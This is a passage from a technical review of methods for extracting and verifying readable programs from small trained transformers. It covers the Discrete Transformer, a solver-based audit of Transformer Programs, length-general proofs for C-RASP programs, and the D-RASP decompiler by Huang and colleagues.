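A method that can only return formulas built from certain operations will look better on tasks that have such formulas. Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from the MIPS benchmark but left out those whose rules PySR's standard operations cannot express, such as checking whether a string of bits is a palindrome. They state this openly, but their success rate of 20 out of 24 therefore applies only to tasks these operations can express. It does not indicate how often the method would work on a task whose rule nobody knows, as with a trained network that someone needs to decode.

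The choice of tasks also affects the comparison with MIPS. Of the 62 MIPS tasks, 22 reappear in the new benchmark. MIPS had solved 19 of those 22, but only 13 of the 40 that do not reappear, so matching MIPS on the shared tasks mostly means solving tasks that MIPS had also solved. Expressibility cannot explain every omission, since the missing tasks include the sum of the last three numbers, which should be easy for both methods. Zhang and colleagues also credit MIPS with perfect scores on the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, but neither task is on Michaud and colleagues' list. That list instead has the maximum and minimum of all numbers so far, and MIPS failed on both of those tasks.

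For nonlinear tasks, Zhang and colleagues added operations such as ReLU to PySR's list. This is sensible if the goal is a readable formula, but it uses some knowledge of what the answer will look like.

Addition modulo 3 shows how much the list can influence an explanation. MIPS includes the remainder among its operations and returns (b + a) % 3, where % means "remainder after division by". The Discrete Transformer's list has division but no remainder. If s is the sum of the two numbers, its published program simplifies to approximately

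0.9 + 0.155s − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53)

| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published program | −0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When both numbers are 0, 1 or 2, their sum is at most 4, and the program's rounded output is always right, though it would be wrong for a sum of 5. The formula passes through the required points without expressing the idea of a remainder, and someone who saw only the formula would have trouble recognising the task. Whether a rule counts as expressible therefore depends partly on how long and strange a formula one is willing to accept.

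### How the restriction affects the algorithm

The components included in a network can also determine which algorithm it learns. To compute the maximum of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally uses a sub-MLP, and its program reduces to y + ReLU(x − y), the identity that network A also used. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the sub-MLPs and trained again, the network still learned a correct program, but this one used an attention head to pick out the larger number and copy it.

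They obtained a similar result by hiding information. In a simulation of a weight on a spring, the network usually learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

where y is the position and x the outside force. When the researchers hid the last two positions, it learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

The second rule follows from the first. Applying the first rule one step earlier gives yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁, and substituting this for yₜ₋₁ in the first rule cancels the two yₜ₋₂ terms.

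Zhang and colleagues regard this control as an advantage. Scientists often want a law in a particular form, and with this design they can steer the network towards that form or collect several equivalent ones. They also say that the design "intentionally trades expressivity for interpretability", and that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as sequences get longer.

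That is a good answer if the aim is to find a readable algorithm for a task, but it does not help much with decoding existing transformers. An ordinary transformer that computes a maximum might use its MLP, its attention or both, and neither of the restricted networks shows which.

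## Checking restricted programs exhaustively and with a solver

The accuracy figures for Transformer Programs in the previous section were measured per symbol on samples of inputs, so they don't show whether any program is completely correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke examined this question in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, published in October 2026. They trained 2,160 models, one for each combination of nine tasks, 48 settings of layers, heads and MLPs, and five random starts. Seven of the tasks come from Friedman and colleagues. The other two, which add numbers of one or two digits, come from a student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, *Learning Transformer Programs even better*. One of these addition tasks uses letters to mark the place of each digit as a hint.

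The audit scores whole answers as well as single symbols. The two scores can differ a lot, because one wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong. If a program gets each of seven symbols right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right only about 70% of the time. The table gives the best program for each task, first with standard training and then after the researchers tried to improve the training.

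| Task | Symbols correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers after changes to training | Wrong answer found after the changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | No |
| Sort | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | No |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Brackets of one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Brackets of two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
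| Count equally frequent symbols | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100.00% | No |
| Rank by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
| Add | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Add with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The improvement in ranking is hard to interpret because the later figure comes from a larger model whose choices were not yet discrete and from a test set with more ties.

### Searching for a wrong answer

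To look for errors that the samples had missed, the researchers used Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. An existing tool translates a trained model's operations and weights into conditions on an unknown input of a fixed length, then adds the condition that the output breaks the task's specification.

If Z3 finds an input that meets every condition, the researchers run the extracted Python code on it and count an error only if the code's answer is wrong. If Z3 proves no such input exists, the program is right on every input of that length, provided the conditions describe the program and the task correctly. If Z3 runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

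The proviso about the task mattered for ranking. The specification had no rule for ordering symbols that occur equally often, so a program could have passed the check and still been wrong.

### Seven copies of the symbol 4

In the counting task, the program replaces each symbol with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Inputs contain one to seven symbols, each from 0 to 5. One trained program was right on every example in its test sample, but when the input is seven copies of the symbol 4, it returns 6 at every position instead of 7.

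The extracted code shows why. One rule marks every position that contains a 4 and adds up the marks, which correctly gives 7. The last step then scores each possible answer and returns the highest-scoring one. The possible answers are the column names in a file of weights, which run only from 1 to 6, so the program cannot output 7.

The columns come from the training data, which contained no example with the answer 7. This is unsurprising, since seven random symbols from a set of six have a 1 in 46,656 chance of all being the same, and the standard recipe uses only 20,000 examples of all lengths.

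To find out how common such errors were, Lee and colleagues ran a second model of the same design on every possible input. The number of inputs is

6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ + 6⁶ + 6⁷ = 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 + 46,656 + 279,936 = 335,922

The model was wrong on 42 of the inputs. Six were the inputs with seven identical symbols. In the other 36, one symbol occurred six times. The missing column cannot explain those 36 errors, because 6 was among the available answers. The model was still right on 99.99% of inputs, and a uniform random sample of 2,000 would miss all 42 errors about 78% of the time.

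The researchers then retrained the whole model from five random starts, with many more examples in which one symbol fills most of the input. All five models were right on all 335,922 inputs. These tests used the networks with their choices made discrete, not the Python code.

Sorting was harder to repair. With standard training, five models each missorted between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs. One of the first recipes with extra repeated symbols raised this to as many as 579. After about 30 retraining runs, a single model sorted every input correctly. Choosing the best of 30 models by their scores on a sample would tend to exaggerate the winner's accuracy, but this model was checked on every input, so its result is valid. The training recipe is still unreliable.

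Hidden errors also occur in transformers without such restrictions. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) describes transformers trained to recognise whether a binary addition is correct, with 150 models at each of three lengths. At ten bits, ten models passed strict checks on training and validation examples but made errors elsewhere, and no two of them shared an error in the held-out test set. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but choosing them requires knowing where the errors are, and random sampling needs far more examples.

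### What the solver costs

On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to check one program on inputs of length seven, including the start marker. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

Simple enumeration would probably have been faster at the shorter length too. There are only 46,656 inputs with six symbols, and the solver averaged about an eighth of a second per input. A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to run, such as the 4¹⁵ (about a billion) sequences of 15 brackets of two types. The search found wrong answers on that task, but ordinary testing had already shown that the program failed on about 4% of inputs. Every program that the audit showed to be correct had few enough inputs to run them all.

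Theory gives some reason to expect these checks to need a lot of computation. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that for an idealised class of transformers, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some input produces a given output. If the input length has a limit, the problem becomes solvable but is NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written. All known methods for NP-complete problems can take exponential time. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers are equivalent is intractable in general.

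These results concern the worst case, so a particular small program may be much easier to check. If a bound on the output is enough, a formal check can also avoid searching. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* describes an algorithm that can prove that a given string determines a model's output, regardless of what text up to a set length follows the string. The running time grows roughly with the cube of that length, while the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. The tests used a single-layer transformer with an ordinary MLP.

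### Code that differs from the model

Results from checking the extracted code apply to the trained model only if the two behave alike. One addition model got 90.50% of sums completely right at its 71st pass through the data, when its choices were still soft blends of several options. The code that Lee and colleagues extracted from the same saved model got the digits right in 14.16% of sums.

If the standard schedule applied, the temperature at that point was still about 1.3. An option with a score of 2 would receive only 59% of the weight against rivals with scores of 1 and 0, so extraction would discard much of what the model was using. Longer training did not solve the problem, and the same run had fallen to 56.12% after 500 passes. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, five models all exceeded 99.89% while their choices were soft, but their final programs scored between 32%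 and 100%.

Friedman and colleagues suggested that training, rather than the restricted design, was the main obstacle. These losses support that view, because a good solution existed during training and then disappeared. But they don't show that the discrete operations could have expressed the same solution.

### What it costs to build a task from restricted operations

Lee and colleagues also wrote correct programs by hand for seven of the tasks, including addition. In each column of a sum, digits that total 10 or more produce a carry, and digits that total 8 or less stop one. If they total 9, the column passes on any carry that arrives from the right, so in 999 + 1 the carry travels through every column.

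The hand-written program moves carries one column per layer, so it needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers, or 22 layers for 20 digits. The researchers do not claim that n + 2 is the minimum. Computer hardware can combine carries in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of n, so a shallower program may exist. The best learned program for addition made mistakes with carries, returning 31 instead of 41 for 19 + 22.

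Ranking needs only two layers but a very large lookup table. An attention head in a Transformer Program can test whether two values match, but it cannot directly test whether one position comes before another, which is necessary for breaking ties. The hand-written program therefore collects each symbol's count and first position and looks up the answer in a table whose size grows roughly as N^V for inputs of length N with V different symbols.

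With six symbols and a length of 8, N^V is 262,144. That is not much smaller than the number of possible inputs, so the table is hardly shorter than a list of every answer. The difference is greater for longer inputs. At length 16, N^V is about 17 million, while there are nearly 3 trillion possible inputs.

This table also reads many variables at once, whereas each MLP that Friedman and colleagues trained read only two. The hand-written program therefore does not show that those models could have ranked symbols perfectly, even with ideal training.

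### Proofs for inputs of any length

The audit's checks don't cover inputs longer than those it examined. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, remove this limit for C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. To check whether brackets of one type are balanced, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the two counts are equal at the end.

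They translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has automatic checkers. A checker can prove a claim for strings of every length by induction, showing that the claim holds at the first position and that, if it holds at one position, it also holds at the next. If the claim is false, the checker returns a string that violates it.

Jiang and colleagues used this to search for simpler versions of known programs. When a candidate differed from the original, they added the checker's counterexample to the search data and tried again. Within their time limit, they found a program and proved it equivalent to the original for 15 of 18 formal languages. Checking took between 10 and 91 seconds for each. No method can decide equivalence in every case, because even deciding whether a C-RASP program accepts a trivial language is impossible in general. The programs come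 from a search over code, so the proofs do not cover any trained transformer.

Two papers from November 2026 prove properties of trained networks with special designs. Some networks in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) add up contributions from any number of objects and cap the total. If each object contributes at least 0.5 and the cap is 2, four objects are enough to reach it, and adding more changes nothing. Checking zero to three objects, plus one case for "four or more", therefore covers every possible number. The procedure either proves that the extracted program matches the target, finds a confirmed counterexample, or reaches no conclusion.

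*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) studies trained controllers that move between a finite number of states. The researchers matched the extracted states to the phases of a known algorithm and proved that each allowed step preserves the match. By induction, the controllers are correct for binary and decimal arithmetic on numbers of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs. This result is much stronger than a check of two-digit sums, but the researchers already knew which algorithm to look for.

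### Checkable and understood

The ranking programs are readable but still hard to understand. Lee and colleagues examined one from standard training, with 2,145 lines of Python, and one from the improved training, with 2,022. Each has 96 components (64 attention heads and 32 MLPs). Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a program should return 4, 3, 1, because 4 occurs most often and 1 least often. The first program returns 4, 4, 1 and the second 4, 1, 1.

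The researchers traced the second symbol of each answer. The table shows how one counting rule affects the scores, separately from the effect of the rest of the program.

| Program and candidate answer | Score from everything else | Effect of one count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 3 (correct) | 15.894 | −8.584 | 7.310 |
| Standard training, 4 (returned) | 15.797 | −1.445 | 14.353 |
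| Improved training, 3 (correct) | 17.165 | −8.129 | 9.036 |
| Improved training, 1 (returned) | 11.629 | 2.142 | 13.771 |

In both programs the count is correct, but the weights applied to it favour a wrong answer. This explains one error in each program, but not how the programs rank symbols in general, and the researchers did not recover either algorithm. The count can also feed into later operations, so subtracting its direct effect does not show what the program would do without it.

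A correct program can be just as strange, and a complete check proves that its answers are right without explaining why. When a retrained counting program receives seven copies of 4, its direct count of seven favours the answer 6. The program still returns 7 because another component adds up the counts at all seven positions, which gives 49, and the weight on that sum favours 7 strongly enough to put it ahead of 6.

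A model can be run on every input without restricting its operations, as the work on modular addition showed. In the audit, the restriction instead made the model easier to translate into conditions for Z3 and let the researchers trace the wrong answer for seven copies of 4 to a missing column. A compact proof of the kind Gross and colleagues introduced is a stricter test of understanding than running the model on every input.

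*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes an MLP that was checked but not decoded. The task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, a solver could verify a small circuit directly. At the scale of GPT-2, small circuits for this task and a similar one with brackets often fitted all the prompts used to find them, then failed on a few new ones. One bracket circuit, for instance, got 255 of 256 right. The only bracket circuit that made no errors on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads.

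Somani therefore modified the larger model, replacing an attention head with a short rule and removing the steps that rescale the residual stream. The resulting circuit consists of the first MLP block, the rule and the final scores. It provably chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even if every entry of the final vector shifts by up to 0.01. These shifts allow infinitely many vectors, which can't be tested one by one.

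The MLP in this circuit keeps its trained weights. For each prompt, the verifier works out which neurons receive positive inputs and which receive negative ones. With those signs fixed, the block is linear and the rest is exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't require a description of what the neurons compute. The proof does not establish that the model relies on this circuit alone. Before the modification, the model was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the two attention heads that Somani had first selected for the task removed.

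A solver can also test an explanation instead of a model. In another experiment, Somani wrote a short program to describe a quotation-mark circuit, and the program matched every example in the dataset. The solver compared the program with a small network that imitates the circuit and found that they disagree on the three-symbol input `!"!`. The circuit and the network both output a single quotation mark for this input, while the program outputs a double one.

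## Matching ordinary transformers to a library of operations

Somani wrote that program by hand, but a method that Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 extracts the program from the network automatically. They train small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way and limit only the operations that the explanation may use. Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer instead restrict the network before training, and the earlier decompilers worked on networks compiled with Tracr.

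### From transformer to program

The language D-RASP (Decompiled RASP) keeps RASP's select, aggregate and elementwise instructions. A program starts with two variables, which hold the token at each position and the position itself. Aggregation uses the same kind of weighted average as a real attention head, and an elementwise operation stands for an MLP. D-RASP also adds a "project" instruction, which turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

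One extracted program finds the most frequent letter in a string. Leaving out a setting for special markers, it reads:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line averages all the tokens so far with equal weights, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses each letter's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into probabilities. For "obro", the letter "o" has the largest share, so it gets the highest probability.

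This program came from a four-layer transformer whose direct translation into D-RASP has 16,201,616 lines. The translation is this long because it gives a separate variable to every route information can take through the network. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 at the end. Heads compare variables in pairs, and the 2,000 variables that enter the last layer form 4 million pairs for each of its four heads. Those 16 million comparisons make up nearly the whole program. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task starts at 56 lines and ends at the same three lines, so the size of the reduction mostly reflects how inefficient the direct translation was. The reduction also involves no decoding of MLPs, because the final program doesn't contain any.

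Huang and colleagues prove that the direct translation is exact under one condition, which concerns layer normalization. This is the step that rescales the residual stream before each block:

γ(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation computed from the whole vector, so nobody can follow one contribution through the division separately from the others. The proof therefore requires a network in which a constant can replace the division, leaving γ′(x − mean) + β. In practice, the researchers train these constants and check how much the network's answers change.

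### What happens to an MLP

The direct translation turns each MLP into an elementwise operation that takes every variable available at that point as input and applies the original weights. This operation is still an arbitrary function, so the translation doesn't explain what the MLP computes. Four steps are meant to make it more informative.

Huang and colleagues begin by removing inputs that don't matter. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original ones. A closed gate replaces the input with a learned constant. An MLP is removed if nothing left in the program uses its output.

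They then try to split an MLP that still has several inputs into a sum of functions with one input each:

f(v₁, v₂) ≈ f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂)

Each new function is itself a small MLP, which the researchers train to keep the transformer's final answers the same. A one-input function is easier to inspect, and it can still use information about many tokens because a single variable can hold a histogram of them.

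Some functions cannot be split into a sum of one-input functions. One of the networks recognises strings with an even number of a's. Its MLP receives the current position i and the position s of the start marker, which varies between inputs, and it should allow the string to end only when i − s is even. No sum f₁(i) + f₂(s) can give the score for ending, because it would have to be positive for (i, s) = (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative for (0, 1) and (1, 0), yet both pairs of scores add up to f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). Huang and colleagues failed to split this MLP and kept it as an operation with two inputs.

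The third step is the library. For an MLP operation with input x and output v, a computer applies each library function to x, calls the result w, and finds the matrix C that minimizes

‖v − Cw‖²

over a sample of inputs. It then puts w in place of v and merges C into the matrices that use the result. Huang and colleagues keep the replacement only if the whole program still agrees with the network often enough, with 90% of inputs as their general standard. A poor fit to v is therefore acceptable if the error makes no difference to the answers.

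One operation in the library, "no change", returns its input as it is. A match means the nonlinearity is unnecessary for that input, though the MLP may still transform it, since C can be any linear map. Another operation, "hard-max", keeps only the largest entry. Each column of C is then the average MLP output over the inputs on which a given entry was largest, so the match is close if the output depends on little besides which entry is largest.

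How much a match reveals depends on the input. If x is a single token, stored as a vector with one 1 and zeros elsewhere, "no change" fits every possible function perfectly, because C can list the right output for each token. C is then a lookup table, which researchers still have to interpret. If x is a histogram, "no change" fits only functions that are close to linear, so a match is evidence that the function is close to linear.

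If no library function works, a person inspects examples. The software collects the MLP's inputs and follows its outputs through the rest of the program to find which tokens they favour or which positions they make a later head attend to. This is more careful than converting the MLP's output directly into token scores, a common shortcut that can be misleading if the output mainly acts through a later head.

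Tracing each output separately can give the wrong effect when one MLP feeds another through a head that averages several positions. For example, a ReLU applied to the average of 2 and −2 gives 0, but the average of their separate ReLUs is 1. The software prints a warning in such cases.

### Which networks they could decompile

The researchers used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Other researchers had conjectured that transformers can handle longer inputs than they were trained on when the task has a short RASP program. If the networks can do this because they have learned such programs, it should be possible to extract the programs.

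A network counted as decompiled if some program reached a match accuracy of 90%. This measure is fairly strict, because a program matches the network on an input only if it gives the same answer at every scored position. For each task, the table covers the network that performed best on long inputs, counting only networks with at least 90% accuracy on lengths 101 to 150.

| | Coped with longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not cope | Of these, decompiled |
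|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The link between handling long inputs and being decompilable is less exact in a follow-up experiment with ten random starts for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Huang and colleagues decompiled two of the ten networks trained on a task that interleaves three majority votes, though none of the ten handled long inputs. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols appears more than once, all ten networks handled long inputs, but the team decompiled only seven. So no network in the main set that failed on longer inputs could be decompiled, but this isn't true of every network they trained.

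Part of the link between handling longer inputs and being decompilable comes from how Huang and colleagues measured it. They compared programs with networks on lengths up to 150, so a program has to reproduce the mistakes of a network that breaks down after 50 tokens. They repeated the first pruning stage, using only short inputs, on six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest ones. Three became decompilable. For the other three, the match was still close to zero after layer normalization was made linear. Huang and colleagues point out that programs for short inputs would not explain why the networks fail on long ones, but such programs could still explain how the networks get the short ones right.

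The random starts also provide some of the best evidence that the programs aren't accidents of the search. All ten networks for finding the most frequent letter gave the same program, although pruning left seven different arrangements of heads and connections. Pruning left all ten sorting networks with the same arrangement. In the main set, 21 networks have programs with parts to compare, and for 10 of them every sufficiently accurate pruning run gave the same program. *Decompiling Transformers*, an interactive web page by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers compare the runs.

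### How many MLPs the library explained

Huang and colleagues judge decompilation mainly by whether a pruned program with linear layer normalization matches the network. A program can pass that test before anyone has compared its MLPs with the library, so calling a network "decompiled" does not mean that its MLPs have been matched to library operations.

The appendices contain 22 programs, taken from transformers with a total of 41 MLP blocks. The counts below show what happened to those blocks.

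| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| MLP blocks removed entirely | about 30 of 41 |
| MLP operations left in the programs | 13 |
| Of these, matched to a library function | 3 |
| Of these, left for a person to read | 10 |

Splitting can turn one block into several operations, so the rows don't add up to 41. Huang and colleagues report that 19% of MLP operations were matched, slightly below the 3 in 13 counted here. Their figure would fit 3 in 16, perhaps because they count an operation again when its result is used in several places. By either count, the library did worse on MLPs than on the other instructions, where it replaced 34% of the select operations and 30% of the projections.

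Most of the MLPs were therefore pruned rather than matched to an operation in the library. Many of the tasks hardly need an MLP. In a counting task, for example, the network receives 12 and 16 and must write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. The extracted program adds 1 by using a matrix that maps each number to the next, without an MLP. Its one remaining MLP operation helps decide when to stop.

One of the three matches comes from the task of copying strings with no repeated pairs. The MLP combines the current symbol with the two before it, and the matching library function is a Cartesian product, which has a separate entry for every possible triple. A later attention head uses the triples to find where the last two symbols previously appeared together, and the program outputs the symbol that followed them.

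The program has nine lines, but that count greatly understates its length. The alphabet has 16 ordinary symbols, so there are 16³ = 4,096 triples, and the line that compares triples with triples contains a matrix with more than 16 million entries. A person can summarise the matrix because it follows a simple pattern. As with single tokens, a separate entry for every combination can fit almost any function of the three symbols. The match identifies which symbols the MLP combines, but a reader has to work out from the later matrices what the network does with them. A checkpoint of the same design, saved after 3,300 training steps, yielded a program for the task that used only attention.

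### Two MLPs that a person could read

In the sorting task, the MLP matches no operation in the library but is still easy to describe. The network has one layer and one attention head. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, it should write 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. The head attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and at the separator it attends to the smallest number. Co-author Aleksandra Bakalova writes in a blog post that this step does the "heavy lifting".

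When the network has just written 4, attention produces a histogram with most of its weight on 9 and less on 10 and 15. The MLP sharpens the histogram so that only 9 gets a high score. After 15 there is no larger number, so attention spreads out over the earlier tokens. When the histogram is spread out, the MLP gives the end marker the highest score.

The sharpening seems to be the same operation as hard-max, which is in the library. The stopping rule probably prevented a match, although the researchers don't give a reason. Hard-max picks the largest entry even when the entries are nearly equal, so it could return a number where the network stops. Every answer has an ending, and a wrong ending makes the whole answer count as a mismatch.

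The other example checks brackets. The network reads opening brackets "a" and closing brackets "b", nested at most four deep, and says which symbols may come next. Attention averages all the tokens so far, including the marker at the start. That marker occurs exactly once, so its share of the total serves as a unit for counting. Judging from sample inputs, the MLP applies these rules:

- "a" may come next if share(a) − share(b) < 4 · share(start)
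- "b" may come next if share(a) > share(b)
- the string may end if share(a) = share(b)

| String so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start marker | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | a, end |
| ab | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a, end |
| aab | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | a, b |
| aaaa | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | b |

In the last row, the difference between a and b is 4/5, or four times the start marker's share, so the network allows no fifth opening bracket.

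The programs for other depths are more complicated. For depth 2, attention gives "a" and "b" unequal weights, and the program needs several other lines to complement the MLP, yet it agrees with the network on essentially every sampled input. For depth 12, the program has two MLP operations. After a single opening bracket, one wrongly lowers the score for another "a", and the other raises it enough to correct this. Someone who read only one of these operations would get the rule wrong.

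### What a 90% match leaves open

A program with 90% match accuracy may disagree with the network on one input in ten, as the sorting program does. That program sorts about 90% of inputs correctly, while the network's accuracy was between 98% and 100% depending on length, so most of the disagreements are probably the program's mistakes. Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by "common sense", which is reasonable for a first attempt, but a program could meet it and still miss a whole class of unusual inputs.

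Some of the printed programs fall below the 90% threshold. A second counting program agreed with its network on 94% of inputs after pruning and 86% after the remaining simplifications, and another program ended at 80%. The later steps allow a loss relative to the pruned program, so the final version can end up below 90%. Final agreement averaged 95% across all the decompiled networks.

The inputs are also random samples, which can miss rare errors, as the audit of Transformer Programs showed. Running every input would reveal any such errors for a few of the languages here, but there are more than 10⁴⁵ binary strings of length 150.

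For the ten MLP operations that a person had to read, match accuracy is even weaker evidence. The program that matches the bracket network 99% of the time contains a fitted MLP, not the three rules above. The score therefore tests the program around the MLP but not the rules, which were inferred from sample inputs and outputs. Replacing the MLP with the rules and measuring the match again would test them directly.

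After splitting, the functions that a person reads are newly trained MLPs. They reproduce what the old block contributed to the answers, but with different neurons. As with networks A and B, even a perfect match to a library function would not show how the original neurons compute it.

### Two readings of a failure

When no library function matches, the MLP may have no short description, or the library may be too small. The library was too small for the sorting and bracket MLPs, since a person could describe each in a few lines. Adding a threshold comparison might well have matched the bracket rules, but it would have made the library larger.

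The same ambiguity affects whole networks. Huang and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect to decompile a network that fails on longer inputs, because it probably relies on rules of thumb and has no short program to find. They regard a failure to decompile such a network as an "interesting scientific insight" about transformers, not a fault of the method. Their results give this some support. When they kept the original layer normalization and only tried to remove connections, most of the networks they could not decompile still needed many of their connections.

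The argument doesn't work as a general defence, though, because if every failure shows that there was nothing to find, no failure could count against the method. The researchers concede part of this when they say the method could miss a short program if layer normalization can't be made linear or the MLPs can't be split, though they say this seems uncommon.

Huang and colleagues' results include five cases where a network may have no short program. In each, the network handled long inputs from a formal language but could not be decompiled, and the obstacle was layer normalization. One of the five languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. Theory predicts that C-RASP, the counting version of RASP, cannot express this language, and Huang and colleagues prove that a limited form of D-RASP is exactly as expressive as C-RASP. It is therefore plausible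 that no short program exists for this network.

It is much less plausible that the network for brackets nested at most three deep has no short program. The researchers extracted programs for depths 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, even though the depth-3 network answered correctly on essentially every test input at all lengths. Changing the 4 in the bracket rules to a 3 gives a short program for the task. The network may not use that program, but a limitation of the method seems at least as likely as a network with no short program. Tests on planted networks, whose programs are known, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

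Huang and colleagues give two answers to the objection about layer normalization. First, they compare every program with the original network, including its normalization, so a program that passes is faithful even though its own normalization is linear. This is a good answer for the programs that pass. Second, they say that the condition tends to hold in networks that handle longer inputs, which are the ones expected to contain short programs. It held for most of these networks, but the five exceptions are more than a third of the formal languages whose networks handled longer inputs.

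The other limits mostly concern scope. The method applies to transformers that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 did, whereas most current language models encode position differently. The researchers chose this design because the theory about longer inputs is best developed for it. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably has no short RASP program, though it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. The most likely candidate is the induction head, a known pattern in language models that finds an earlier copy of the current token and repeats what came after it. Their program for copying strings without repeated symbols works the same way, using two attention steps and no MLP.
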